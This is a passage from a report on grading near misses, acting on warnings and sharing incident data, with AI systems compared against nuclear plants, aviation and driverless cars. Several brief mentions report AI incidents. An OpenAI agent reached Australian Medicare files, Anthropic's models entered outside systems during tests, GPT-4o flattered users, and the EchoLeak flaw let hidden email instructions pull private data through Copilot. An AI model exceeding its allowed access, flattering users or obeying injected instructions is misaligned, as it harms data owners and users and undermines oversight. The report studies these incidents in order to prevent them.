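- At 1 in 10,000, it is an "important" precursor.
- At 1 in 1,000, it is a "significant" precursor, and the NRC includes it in reports to Congress.

The lowest threshold can be higher for events that shut down a reactor. A 2024 transformer fire at the Waterford plant scored 6 in 1,000,000 but did not qualify, because the programme's cut-off was 18 in 1,000,000, the score for a permanent loss of the plant's normal cooling.

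On 10 August 2020, a severe windstorm damaged all six power lines supplying the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and both emergency generators supplied power for about 25 hours. Storm debris clogged a strainer in the water system that cooled one generator, so operators bypassed the strainer. The fuel was not damaged, but the NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) put the probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000, just below the "significant" level. In the most likely accident sequence, both generators and two separate cooling systems would have failed, and operators would not have restored power within 30 minutes. Without the plant's portable backup equipment, the probability of core damage would have been about ten times higher.

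The grade reflects how dangerous an event was, not whether anyone was at fault. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* describes the derecho event as high in risk, even though the emergency systems remained functional and inspectors found no violations.

Grading also prevents minor events from obscuring serious ones. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Counting precursors without grading them would have given each of those two the same weight as any of the other 72.

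However, a grade's accuracy depends on the model used to calculate it. For Duane Arnold, the analysts had little experience of how often the portable equipment fails, so they assumed three times the failure rate of permanent equipment. The models for all plants have included earthquakes only since the end of 2017 and high winds since 2020, and as of 2024 most still lacked fires and floods inside the plant. The work is also slow, with the Duane Arnold analysis taking almost seven months.

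### Can AI near misses be graded?

A rough version seems possible for the hospital's deterioration model, because a false low score leads to harm in only a few ways. In the earlier example, nurses noticed 10 of the 18 low-scoring patients who would have deteriorated without help. The chance that nobody notices a sick patient the model has missed is therefore 8 in 18, or 44%. If one in ten unnoticed patients dies, the nurse's near miss had about a 4% chance of ending in death. A backup alarm that works 99% of the time would reduce that to about 0.04%. The hospital would need its own thresholds, since one death is not comparable to a damaged reactor, but it could use such figures to decide which near misses to investigate first.

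This calculation may underestimate the risk because safeguards can fail together. Nurses may check less often on patients with low scores, which would make them less likely to catch the model's errors. If nurses miss 20% of deteriorating patients when they have no score, a hospital that used this figure instead of 44% would underestimate the risk by more than half. The underestimate could be larger for the backup alarm. If the alarm also treats a late blood result as normal, it will miss the same patients as the model, and the 0.04% should be 4%.

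Similar problems arose at Duane Arnold, where the same debris could clog the strainers for both generators. According to the NRC's *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021), the generators also needed cooling water from a system that they powered. For the strainers, the analysts had estimates of how often such parts fail together, and assumed that 12.6% of clogging events in storm conditions would affect both. No comparable figures exist for most AI safeguards, but a hospital could produce its own by running the model and the backup alarm on the same past patients and counting how many of the model's misses the alarm also missed.

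A system is harder to grade when nobody has mapped the ways it can fail. A reactor's pumps and valves fail in a limited number of ways, and the NRC identified no new ones in its review of precursors from 2015 to 2024. An AI agent that can operate other software may cause harm through a sequence of actions that nobody thought to list. A probability calculated from an incomplete list would be too low, and its precision would make it look more reliable than it is. For such systems, it is probably better to record which safeguards failed, which one stopped the harm, and whether the others depended on the same data or model. If the plausible range for the probability spans more than a factor of 100, analysts could follow Mengesha and colleagues' rule and give no number.

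Driving is a more promising field for numerical grades. When a car brakes for a shadow, its developer can replay the event in a simulator with different reaction times for the driver behind. If 3 in 100 replays end in a collision, the near miss gets a grade of 3%. A large fleet may have enough near misses to reveal a dangerous update within days, while serious crashes might take years. The developer can also check the grades by comparing the number of collisions they predict with the number that occur. Nuclear regulators cannot do this for core damage because it is too rare, but a fleet has enough minor collisions.

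## From warning to corrective action

Grading near misses helps an organisation decide which to investigate first, but it prevents accidents only if someone acts on the result. On 29 January 2025, a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport after more than a decade of warnings about such a collision. The FAA had most of the evidence of the hazard and had turned down proposals to reduce it.

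### The collision

That evening a controller asked an American Airlines regional jet to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. The approach to runway 33 crosses the Potomac, where an Army Black Hawk was flying south on Helicopter Route 4, a charted path with a ceiling of 200 feet. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, half a mile from the airport, and all 67 people aboard died.

The helicopter was above its altitude ceiling, but the ceiling gave little protection anyway. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy explains that a helicopter at the 200-foot ceiling over the river's eastern shore would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet landing on runway 33. Controllers relied on visual separation, in which a pilot agrees to watch for the other aircraft and avoid it. The helicopter's crew twice said they had the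 jet in sight, but the recordings suggest they never knew a collision was coming.

The last safeguards failed within seconds. An alert sounded in the tower, and the controller told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment, which blocked the instruction. The jet's collision-avoidance equipment announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact. It could not issue a command to climb because its designers had disabled such commands below 900 feet during descent to limit nuisance alerts.

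### Who held the data

Six weeks later the NTSB announced that it had found 15,214 "close-proximity events" near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. According to FlightGlobal, each event involved an airliner and a helicopter coming within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

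Homendy at first described the source as a voluntary reporting system. The final analysis gives the same rate, about 390 events a month, for ARIA, an FAA program that calculates the distances between aircraft from their positions, so recording these events did not depend on anyone's willingness to report them. Homendy's testimony and a staff presentation by Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, describe several sources, including ARIA.

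| Source | What it held on the Washington area | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' confidential reports | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines reviewed their own; FAA air traffic staff had limited access |
| Controllers' confidential reports | 520 reports on all subjects, January 2011 to August 2023 | Available to FAA air traffic staff |
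| Collision-avoidance orders, received on the ground | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles | The national data pool did not actively monitor them |
| ARIA | About 390 close encounters a month | FAA staff reviewed the events it flagged |
| PDARS, an FAA radar-based system | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA did not use it to track such encounters |
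| Army safety reports | No near misses between aircraft | Pilots hardly used the system |

The 85 pilot reports are a separate count from the 85 serious events.

PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, could not see the ARIA or PDARS data. The Army did not take part in the national data pool, did not ask the FAA for data and had no flight data monitoring for its helicopters. Such monitoring would probably have revealed a problem, because 49% of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded the altitude limits at least once. Poor data sharing helps explain why the airline and the Army missed the danger, but not why the FAA did, since its air traffic organisation had at least some access to every civilian source in the table.

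### Why the pattern went unnoticed

ARIA flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 for review by FAA quality-assurance staff. The staff classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period.

The reviewers mainly asked whether anyone had broken a rule. A helicopter pilot who had agreed to keep a jet in sight could pass close to it without breaking one, so each event could look acceptable by itself. Reviewers did not normally search for voluntary reports of the same event, and did not consult the operators involved. An FAA manager acknowledged that one reviewer might see a possible collision where another did not.

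Reviewing events one at a time could not show how often helicopters and jets met in the same place. When investigators mapped the radar data after the accident, the encounters clustered in several areas, including the accident site. The FAA's rules required a yearly review of each helicopter route chart, which would have been a natural time to draw such a map. The FAA could not produce records of any review for Washington.

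Many helicopter operators did not know they had been in close encounters. A helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment can trigger an alarm in an airliner while its own pilot hears nothing. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its helicopters had triggered such alarms. PSA often reviewed its own pilots' alarms several months late, by which time it can be hard to identify the other aircraft.

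### What the controllers proposed and what staff feared

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, close to the site of the later accident, the tower's controllers formed a working group that proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA had not adopted it. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying the term applied to movement on the ground.

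Some FAA staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One air traffic safety specialist would not talk to them until her retirement was final. She then described harassment for objecting to unsafe practices and said staff had broken the rules by not reporting some events. Homendy told senators that retaliation occurred even after the organisations at the NTSB's hearing had promised to prevent it, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*.

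Fear is unlikely to have been the main reason for the failure, though it may have kept some information from managers. Controllers said they felt comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, and they sent it about 40 reports a year. Army pilots also generally felt free to raise concerns with their superiors, but those in the brigade concerned filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. A safe reporting channel was therefore not enough in either organisation.

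### What the Board concluded and recommended

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of the helicopter route first among the causes. It then says the FAA failed to review routes and data regularly, failed to act on recommendations, and relied too heavily on visual separation. The Board also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to avoid the jet, the tower's workload, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

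Two of the 50 recommendations deal directly with data on close encounters. One is for the FAA to write an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of such encounters with their locations. The other is for the FAA to promptly notify everyone involved in an encounter.

Because analysts had no common definition, they counted encounters within 500 feet, 1,000 feet or one nautical mile, and early estimates for Washington conflicted. A fixed definition would let them compare airports and years. A public database would also let airlines, local officials and researchers find a cluster the FAA had overlooked. The database should not discourage reporting, because its entries could come from position data instead of confidential reports. Operators who were notified promptly could still retrieve recordings and question crews.

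The NTSB already knew where the collision had happened when it examined the data, which makes the warning look clearer than it was. The map showed other clusters too, and an analyst in 2024 could not have known which of them would be the site of an accident. But the controllers had singled out this part of the route before the collision, and restricting it did not require certainty that an accident would happen there. The FAA removed it from the charts on 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB urgently recommended closing it whenever jets were using the runway.

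### What has happened since

The FAA has started to analyse encounter data more systematically, but in February 2026 Homendy said it still had no simple definition of a close call. The Air Current reported in May that the FAA claimed to have fully addressed seven recommendations and expected to address more than half by the end of 2027. The FAA also promised new ways of sharing data on near midair collisions. The transport department's inspector general planned to begin an audit of the FAA's safety management and data sharing by September.

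On 14 September the NTSB judged the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations "unacceptable". Shepardson (2026) explains in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the label covers disagreement, inadequate alternatives and slow action, so the FAA did not necessarily reject all 11. The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. It could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. On 17 November congressional leaders provisionally agreed to require it, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, but they had not settled the rules for military aircraft.

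The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published their own report the next day. It found that the FAA had not consistently used safety data to identify new hazards or to check whether its corrections worked, according to Ryan (2026) in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*.

According to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), the committee behind the report did its own checking and found that over four days in November the airport's controllers assigned no altitudes to helicopters, although the route chart tells pilots to expect one. The committee had found the same omission in recordings from the night of the collision. Since then the FAA had also inserted "should" before every altitude on the chart, which in FAA usage makes the altitude optional, but the altitudes were still binding under its agreement with the Army.

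A smaller correction in California went better. The FAA temporarily lowered the flight pattern at Van Nuys airport by 200 feet to keep its traffic away from jets landing at nearby Burbank. Early results showed fewer collision-avoidance alerts, and the FAA made the change permanent in January 2026, according to AVweb's *NTSB Warns Of Midair Collision Risk At Burbank Airport*. Lighter traffic could also have reduced the alerts, so a count of flights would make the evidence stronger.

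### What to settle before the first alarm

An organisation should settle five matters about its response before a warning arrives, so that it does not have to argue about responsibility while the hazard continues. The hospital entries below are invented examples.

| Decision | What went wrong at Washington | Possible rule for the deterioration model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that obliges a review | No agreed definition of a close encounter | Three similar near misses in 30 days, an alarm from the accuracy test, or one death after a false low score |
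| Owner of the signal | Several offices held data, but none dealt with the overall pattern | A named senior doctor, with a deputy |
| Deadline | The FAA left the proposal to move the route without a clear answer for years | Interim decision within 24 hours, written answer within 30 days |
| Authority to stop operation | Controllers could propose closing the route but could not do it | The senior doctor on duty can turn off the score without asking the provider |
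| Check on the correction | The FAA did not consistently test whether its corrections worked | Compare missed patients on the same wards for three months before and after |

A threshold removes some of the discretion that let reviewers dismiss 874 events one by one. The 85 serious encounters at Washington averaged about 6.5 a quarter, so a rule requiring a review after three in a quarter would have triggered one in an average quarter. The review might still have reached the wrong conclusion, but someone would have had to examine the events together and sign the result.

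The owner needs enough authority to get an answer from other departments. A data analyst who is assigned this task but cannot change clinical practice may find the pattern and then have to persuade someone else to act, as the controllers did. The deadline should apply to the decision, not the full investigation, because the hospital can restrict a model before it knows the cause of a fault.

### Choosing a response for an AI system

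The mildest response is to restrict use. The hospital could hide the score whenever a blood result is late and tell nurses to assess those patients themselves. This removes the suspected hazard and keeps the model available for other patients, but it works only if staff know which cases the fault affects and have time for the extra assessments.

Restoring an earlier version is quick if an update introduced the fault. OpenAI did this within days of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. It is possible only if the provider has kept the old version and the hospital's other software still works with it. Restoring an earlier version won't fix the late-result fault, which has existed since installation. It can also fail when the patients have changed. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis-warning model made by Epic Systems because the pandemic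 had changed its patients and the model was raising spurious alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. An earlier version trained on pre-pandemic patients could well have had the same problem.

Retraining can correct both kinds of fault, but it takes longer and may introduce new errors. The provider should run the new version on the stored cases that the old version got wrong and on a broad sample of cases that it got right. Monitoring then has to start again, as after any update.

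Whatever the remedy, the provider should warn every deployer as soon as it has a credible signal. The nurse's hospital cannot warn the others because it does not know who else uses the model. A useful warning gives the affected versions, the circumstances in which the fault appears and a temporary precaution. It can go out weeks before a corrected version is ready. The provider should withdraw the system only if no restriction would make using it safer than working without it.

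### A driverless fleet taken off the road

The case of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, combined several of these responses. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

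California's motor-vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to install corrected software. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that without the correction, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

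A threshold that required several similar events would have been useless at that rate, because a second event might not have occurred for years. The hospital's rule therefore needs triggers for both a single death and repeated near misses. The case also shows why someone other than the provider needs the power to stop a system, since Cruise halted its fleet nationally only after the regulator had acted.

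Cruise took weeks to correct its software and much longer to get back on the road. It resumed driving in 2024 with human safety drivers, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. The suspension was one cause of that decision, along with lost trust and high costs. Still, a company that expects one disclosed fault to threaten its whole business has a strong reason to play the fault down.

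A recall also needs checking after the new software is installed. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 driverless taxis in December 2025 because their software could let them pass stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district could check Waymo's claim because the school buses carried cameras. Few hospitals have a similar independent record of a model's errors.

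### False alarms and the cost of switching off

Switching off a helpful system needlessly harms the people it would have helped. Suppose a model that predicts patient deterioration prevents ten serious harms a month at one hospital when working properly. Staff suspect that it mishandles late blood results, which affect 1% of its uses. They estimate that the fault, if real, leads to four serious harms a month, because nurses check less often on patients with low scores.

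Even with the fault, the model would prevent more harm than it caused, so switching it off entirely would be a mistake. Hiding the score only when a result is late would avoid four harms a month if the fault is real. If the suspicion is wrong, it would sacrifice 1% of the model's benefit, or 0.1 prevented harms a month. With p as the probability that the fault is real, the restriction is worthwhile if

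4p > 0.1(1 − p),

which is true for any p above about 2.4%. The hospital should therefore act on a weak signal.

The case for switching the model off changes if the fault could affect any patient. Suppose the fault would cause 15 harms a month while the model still prevented 10. Switching the model off would avoid a net 5 harms a month if the fault is real, but would allow 10 harms a month that the model would have prevented if it is not. If p is the probability that the fault is real, a shutdown is worthwhile only when 5p > 10(1 − p), or p is above 67%. The length of a needless shutdown also matters, because at these rates every three days would allow about one harm that the model would have prevented.

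Hospitals will rarely know such figures precisely, but rough estimates are enough to show whether a restriction would do little harm. Making these estimates also requires staff to compare the faulty model with its replacement. The NTSB faced the same question over Route 4, which police and medical helicopters used, and recommended an alternative route along with the closure. A hospital should likewise practise working without the model, since nurses who have relied on a score for years may be slow to return to older methods.

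Frequent false alarms may also dull people's reactions to real ones. Homendy's testimony cites a 2007 study that raised this concern and estimated that 81% to 87% of the 607 conflict alerts it examined in US air traffic control were nuisance alerts. Washington's controllers heard such alerts often. They responded within seconds to the alert before the collision, so there is little sign that they ignored it. But it looked and sounded the same as an alert for a harmless encounter, and the NTSB recommended alerts that vary with the severity of the conflict. The hospital could similarly reserve immediate telephone calls for signals that might justify restricting the model, and review the rest weekly.

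### Telling the people affected

In the Australian case described earlier, an OpenAI agent gained access to files on the government's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September.

The dates imply that discovery took between 32 and 91 days, and that OpenAI took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Routine log reviews would shorten the first delay. Shortening the second requires a named person who must send a first notice by a fixed time, regardless of the legal deadline and even if the cause is still unknown.

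OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox, which suggests that it had no agreed contact for urgent reports to that agency. The hospital and its provider can avoid this by exchanging names and telephone numbers for contacts on duty at all hours, and by sending a practice warning to test them. If the provider learns on a Friday night that its model mishandles late blood results, an email to the hospital's general inquiries address might go unread until Monday, and by then the model would have scored every patient on the wards dozens of times.

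## Who holds and controls the data

A provider can investigate its model's missed patients only if it can see what happened to them. The hospital needs to know what the model received and which version was running. Their contract may state who "owns" the data, but that word runs together four questions:

- Who holds the data, and can therefore delete it?
- Who may read it?
- Who may use it, and for what?
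- Who can compel its release?

US law on cars shows that owning data can give little control over it. Event data recorders save a few seconds of data around a crash, and the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes that data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. But most owners can't read it without specialist equipment, and a court can order its release without their consent.

The table answers the four questions for typical US cases.

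| Setting | Who holds it | Who may read it | Permitted use | Who can compel release | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline flight data | The airline | Its monitoring team, and outside analysts without names | Safety | Courts and accident investigators | Each airline lacks its rivals' flights |
| Data from a private car | The car's recorder and the maker's servers | The maker, and the owner for crash data | Depends on the owner's consent and the maker's terms | Courts and the safety regulator | The owner lacks the record of what the software detected |
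| Hospital data on a purchased model | The hospital has outcomes, the provider has version history | Each its own part, plus what the contract allows | Care and quality checks, with the provider's use set by contract | Courts and regulators | The provider lacks outcomes, the hospital lacks other hospitals' results |
| Logs of a general-purpose model inside another firm's product | The model's developer, the software firm and the deployer | Each its own part | Set by a chain of contracts | Courts and regulators, while the logs exist | Nobody has the input, the product's settings and the outcome together |

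### Cars, hospitals and borrowed models

An event data recorder saves data only when a crash or similar jolt triggers it. If a car brakes for a shadow and isn't hit, its recorder will probably save nothing. The manufacturer may have received the camera images and the software's classification of the shadow, but the driver has no simple way to get them.

A lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida depended partly on such data. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers it did not have key data from the car, and that an expert the lawyers hired then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla's lawyers denied that the company had deliberately hidden anything. The federal safety regulator can demand such data, but it has let companies claim the software version and crash description as confidential, so the public may not learn which version was involved.

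When a hospital buys a model, the hospital and the provider each hold part of the evidence. If the product relies on a general-purpose model, at least one more company is involved. Suppose a software firm sells hospitals a tool that drafts discharge letters by sending patients' notes to another company's model. One letter leaves out a blood thinner, and the patient has a stroke six weeks later. The hospital has the letter and knows about the stroke. The software firm has its standing instructions to the model and the code that shortened the notes before sending them. The model's developer received the exact text, which would show whether the blood thinner was still in it, but may have deleted that text by the time of the stroke.

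Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. A missing blood thinner would not breach those policies, so the longer period would not apply. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers agreements under which the companies store nothing by default. Hospitals have good privacy reasons to want such an agreement, so logs may be missing in settings where a mistake can injure someone.

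The software firm can largely solve this by keeping its own copy of what it sent and received, along with the developer's identifier for the request. OpenAI's feedback channel already works similarly. A user can attach a conversation's identifier to a complaint, and OpenAI can then find the logs.

### How US airlines pool their data

Competing US airlines let the same analysts search their flight data. The FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in October 2007. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs a federally funded research centre, operates the programme. According to *No Turning Back* (Rosenkrans, 2011), each airline signs an agreement with MITRE's centre, which gives ASIAS analysts network access to de-identified flight data and staff reports. The analysts combine these with weather, radar and other records. By April 2011 they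 could search data from 7.7 million flights.

The agreed limits on use are short:

1. Analysts may use the data only to advance safety.
2. They work with de-identified airline data.
3. Reporting is non-punitive.
4. An executive board from government and industry must approve each analysis.

In return, members receive results early and can compare themselves with the industry. An airline might learn that its rate of unstable approaches is twice the average, but not which airline has the lowest rate. Airlines outside the programme still get most of the findings at meetings the FAA and the industry hold twice a year.

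The pilots' unions have influence before any data reaches MITRE. The gatekeeper who can link a flight to its crew normally comes from the pilots' association, so an airline that broke its promises would risk losing the pilots' cooperation. ASIAS lists employee groups among those whose trust its data collection depends on. Unions also joined the FAA and the airlines in announcing that they would share summarised ASIAS information with the NTSB, according to AVIONEWS's *US Aviation industry, FAA share safety information with NTSB*.

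In 2011 the FAA's managers told Rosenkrans that the limits had never prevented them from completing a study. By then the programme had contributed to seven national safety measures, most of them meant to reduce unnecessary collision-avoidance alerts. But managers can complete every study the board approves and still miss a hazard that nobody proposed to study. Homeland Security Today's *OIG* reports that the programme covered 41 airlines by September 2020, but that the transport department's inspector general found the FAA had no robust process for prioritising requests for analysis.

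The arrangement also keeps data from the FAA's own inspectors. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2012) reported that airlines' concerns about proprietary data had limited access for most FAA and industry representatives. The follow-up review found that inspectors still couldn't see national trends that might improve their oversight. Without the national rate, an inspector has trouble telling whether an airline's rate of 10 unstable approaches per 1,000 landings is unusual. The FAA agreed to fix this by mid-2022.

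Public agencies can also refuse to share data, and for reasons other than confidentiality agreements. After the Washington collision, NTSB investigators asked for more detailed data from a federal database meant to identify collision risks. They were directed to the FAA's air traffic organisation, which declined because it was worried about duplicating work, according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026).

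### Offshore energy and the statistics law

SafeOCS, a US reporting programme for offshore oil and gas, bases its promises on a statute, whereas ASIAS relies largely on agreements. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs SafeOCS, and the offshore safety regulator sponsors it. Reports fall under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which Congress first passed in 2002 to protect people and companies that answer government surveys. The Bureau may use identifiable reports only for statistics unless the respondent consents to another use. Neither the regulator nor a plaintiff's lawyer can obtain them, and an official who wilfully discloses one faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

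This is stronger protection than a pilot gets from an airline's promise, but it also withholds more from the regulator and the public, who see only aggregate figures. If reports show that one valve keeps failing on one company's rigs, the statisticians can't send an inspector there.

From 2016, offshore operators could meet their legal duty to report failures of well-control equipment by reporting to SafeOCS. They also had to notify the equipment's manufacturer, which could then correct faults without waiting for SafeOCS to publish statistics. In 2023 the regulator dropped the SafeOCS route and required operators to report these failures to it directly. The regulator is responsible for preventing blowouts and evidently wanted to know whose equipment had failed. Confidential statistics may still suit voluntary reports of near misses.

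A statistics law would be an awkward fit for AI because it protects the identity of whoever reports. If the provider of the deterioration model reported a fault, the statisticians could not name the model without revealing the provider. If hospitals reported it, the statisticians might be able to name the model, as long as nobody could identify a hospital.

### What blocks access to AI data

Outsiders can often examine the flawed code in ordinary software. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that flaws in AI are harder to examine because companies keep models and data confidential, and reproducing a vulnerability may require disclosing one or the other. They discuss deliberate attacks, but accidental faults raise the same problem.

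Secrecy makes it harder to explain a fault than to detect it. The hospital can run the same patient's data through the model with and without the late result and see the score change, but it can't tell why the provider's tests missed this or whether a correction covers other missing results. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar limit in EchoLeak, a flaw that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft corrected the flaw, but its public notices left out the details outsiders would need to judge the correction.

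*Personal data.* The detail that makes patients' records useful for investigating a fault can also identify the patient. One standard way to de-identify records under US health-privacy rules removes every date more precise than the year, so an analyst may be unable to tell which version of the model produced a score. A fault investigation will usually need a "limited data set", which the rules also allow. It keeps dates but requires a signed agreement and can be used only for certain purposes. Replacing names with codes doesn't remove the risk of identification, as Sidhu and colleagues note in discussing re-identification attacks.

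A vendor's contract can restrict who sees performance figures or screenshots, even when no patient is identifiable. US rules adopted in 2020 stop developers of certified health-record software from restricting what users say about matters such as usability and security. A company that sells only a risk model may not hold that certification, so the hospital needs to negotiate the same freedom in its contract. It should also ask for notice of every version change, a copy of each input and output, and permission to send fault reports to other hospitals.

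Courts can order companies to preserve evidence, which gives companies that fear such an order a reason to store less data from the start. In May 2025 a federal court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no stored output of theirs to preserve.

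A court can also order the disclosure of safety reports if only a confidentiality contract or an agency policy protects them. After a 2006 airline crash in Lexington, Kentucky, a federal court refused to shield staff safety reports from the victims' families because Congress had not created a privilege for such reports.

### What European law requires and opens

The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Authorities can demand logs from providers, who must also keep their technical documentation for ten years.

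These rules leave three gaps for the hospital. First, the Act gives a detailed list of what to log, but only for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. A deterioration model's log might therefore include the score but omit that a blood result was missing, although a provider would struggle to argue that such a log lets anyone trace the danger. Second, the rule on logs "under their control" gives the hospital little protection when a software firm's supplier holds the log. Third, the discharge-letter tool may not count as high-risk.

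Since September 2025, the EU Data Act has given users of connected products, including cars and many medical devices, the right to obtain the data those products generate and to have it sent to someone else. Data holders may insist on measures to protect trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to share the data. The right does not cover information that a company infers from the data with its own complex algorithms.

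For fault-finding, that exclusion matters more than the trade-secret clause. The driver whose car braked for a shadow could obtain its speed and braking data, but the software's conclusion that the shadow was an obstacle is probably inferred data, so the maker could keep it. A hospital could get the readings from its bedside monitors, but the Act might not give it the risk score that a separate model calculated from them. To get that score, the hospital would have to rely on the logs required by the AI Act or on its own contract.

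### A trusted third party

Rivals' reluctance to show each other their data is one obstacle that an independent body can remove immediately. Bieringer and colleagues want such a body to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents. CANSO (2024), which represents air navigation providers, uses an outside "data steward" for its members' safety comparisons, with written rules on access, use, retention and disclosure. A data steward for AI could receive outcomes from hospitals and version histories from AI providers, match them, and return only the findings.

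Whoever holds the incident data would still need a statute to resist a court order. After an agreement in May 2000, NASA built a copy of its aviation reporting system for the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. NASA's involvement alone would not have kept the reports out of a lawsuit. Connell, in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, credits the system to both agencies' resources and a law that shields the department's safety data from legal discovery.

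Neutrality also limits what a data steward can do. Connell explains that the aviation system stays out of corrective action, and doesn't even monitor it, because any appearance of bias could discourage reports. An AI steward that followed this example might match 600 missed patients to one version of the model but have no power to make the provider respond. Someone else would need that power and enough detail to use it.

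### Analysis where the data sit

A central analyst can also send a query to each hospital and leave the patients' records where they are. In the US drug regulator's Sentinel system, for example, insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format, run the regulator's queries and return the results.

For the deterioration model, the analyst might ask how many patients went to intensive care after the model gave them a low score with a result missing. If 300 hospitals each found two such patients in a year, the total would be 600. But small counts can identify people, so many health agencies withhold them. The US Medicare agency, for example, does not publish counts from 1 to 10. Under such a rule, none of the 300 hospitals could report its count.

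Hospitals can add secret numbers that cancel out, so that an analyst learns their total count but not any individual hospital's count. Suppose three hospitals have counts of 2, 3 and 1. They agree on adjustments of +7, −4 and −3, which sum to zero, and report 9, −1 and −2. The analyst adds these and gets 6, the correct total.

This protects patients well and leaves less data in a central store that a court or a thief could take. It doesn't protect the provider's trade secrets, and the analyst can't read an odd case to find out what went wrong. Every hospital must also define a missed patient the same way.

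### Minimum retention

Logs have to survive until someone suspects a fault. Cases described earlier give a rough idea of how long that takes.

| Case | Delay before discovery | Would 30 days be enough? | Would six months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entering outside systems during tests | At least 12 weeks | No | Yes |
| OpenAI agent's access to Australian health files | 32 to 91 days | No | Yes |
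| Decline of the nausea model in San Francisco | About half a year | No | Barely |
| Mayo Clinic's failing artery model | Up to a year, until the annual review | No | Only in part |

A 30-day retention period would have been too short in all four cases. Four cases are too few to set a rule, however, and the two laboratory cases involved unusual events and companies that had kept their own records. The AI Act's minimum of six months seems adequate for sudden faults but short for gradual ones.

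Storage is rarely a serious objection to keeping records from a model like the hospital's. At 5 kilobytes a score, 12,000 scores a day take up 60 megabytes, or about 22 gigabytes a year. A driving fleet's camera footage is far larger, so its operator has to choose which moments to keep.

Privacy is the better objection, because every stored conversation or patient record is one that someone could steal or demand in court. Ezell and colleagues suggest setting a default retention period for all logs, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and storing logs longer in riskier settings. A hospital could keep full inputs for a year and after that keep only the score, the version and a note of missing results. But a retention rule does not give anyone access to the logs, so the provider could keep complete logs for a year and never show them to the hospital.

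### How much to publish

People who want less published argue that companies will otherwise stop volunteering information. AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* describes an order, first proposed in August 2025, in which the FAA took this view. Under the order, information that companies and other outside participants volunteer through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry, will generally be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, possibly forever. The exemption does not cover suspected crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct, and the FAA may still release de-identified or combined findings.

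The case for publishing more data is that the body holding it may not act on it, as the FAA failed to do before the Washington collision. NTSB (2026) recommended a public database of close encounters, which would let outsiders look for patterns too. Researchers can also check published figures, and a hospital choosing between two risk models needs to know how often each one fails.

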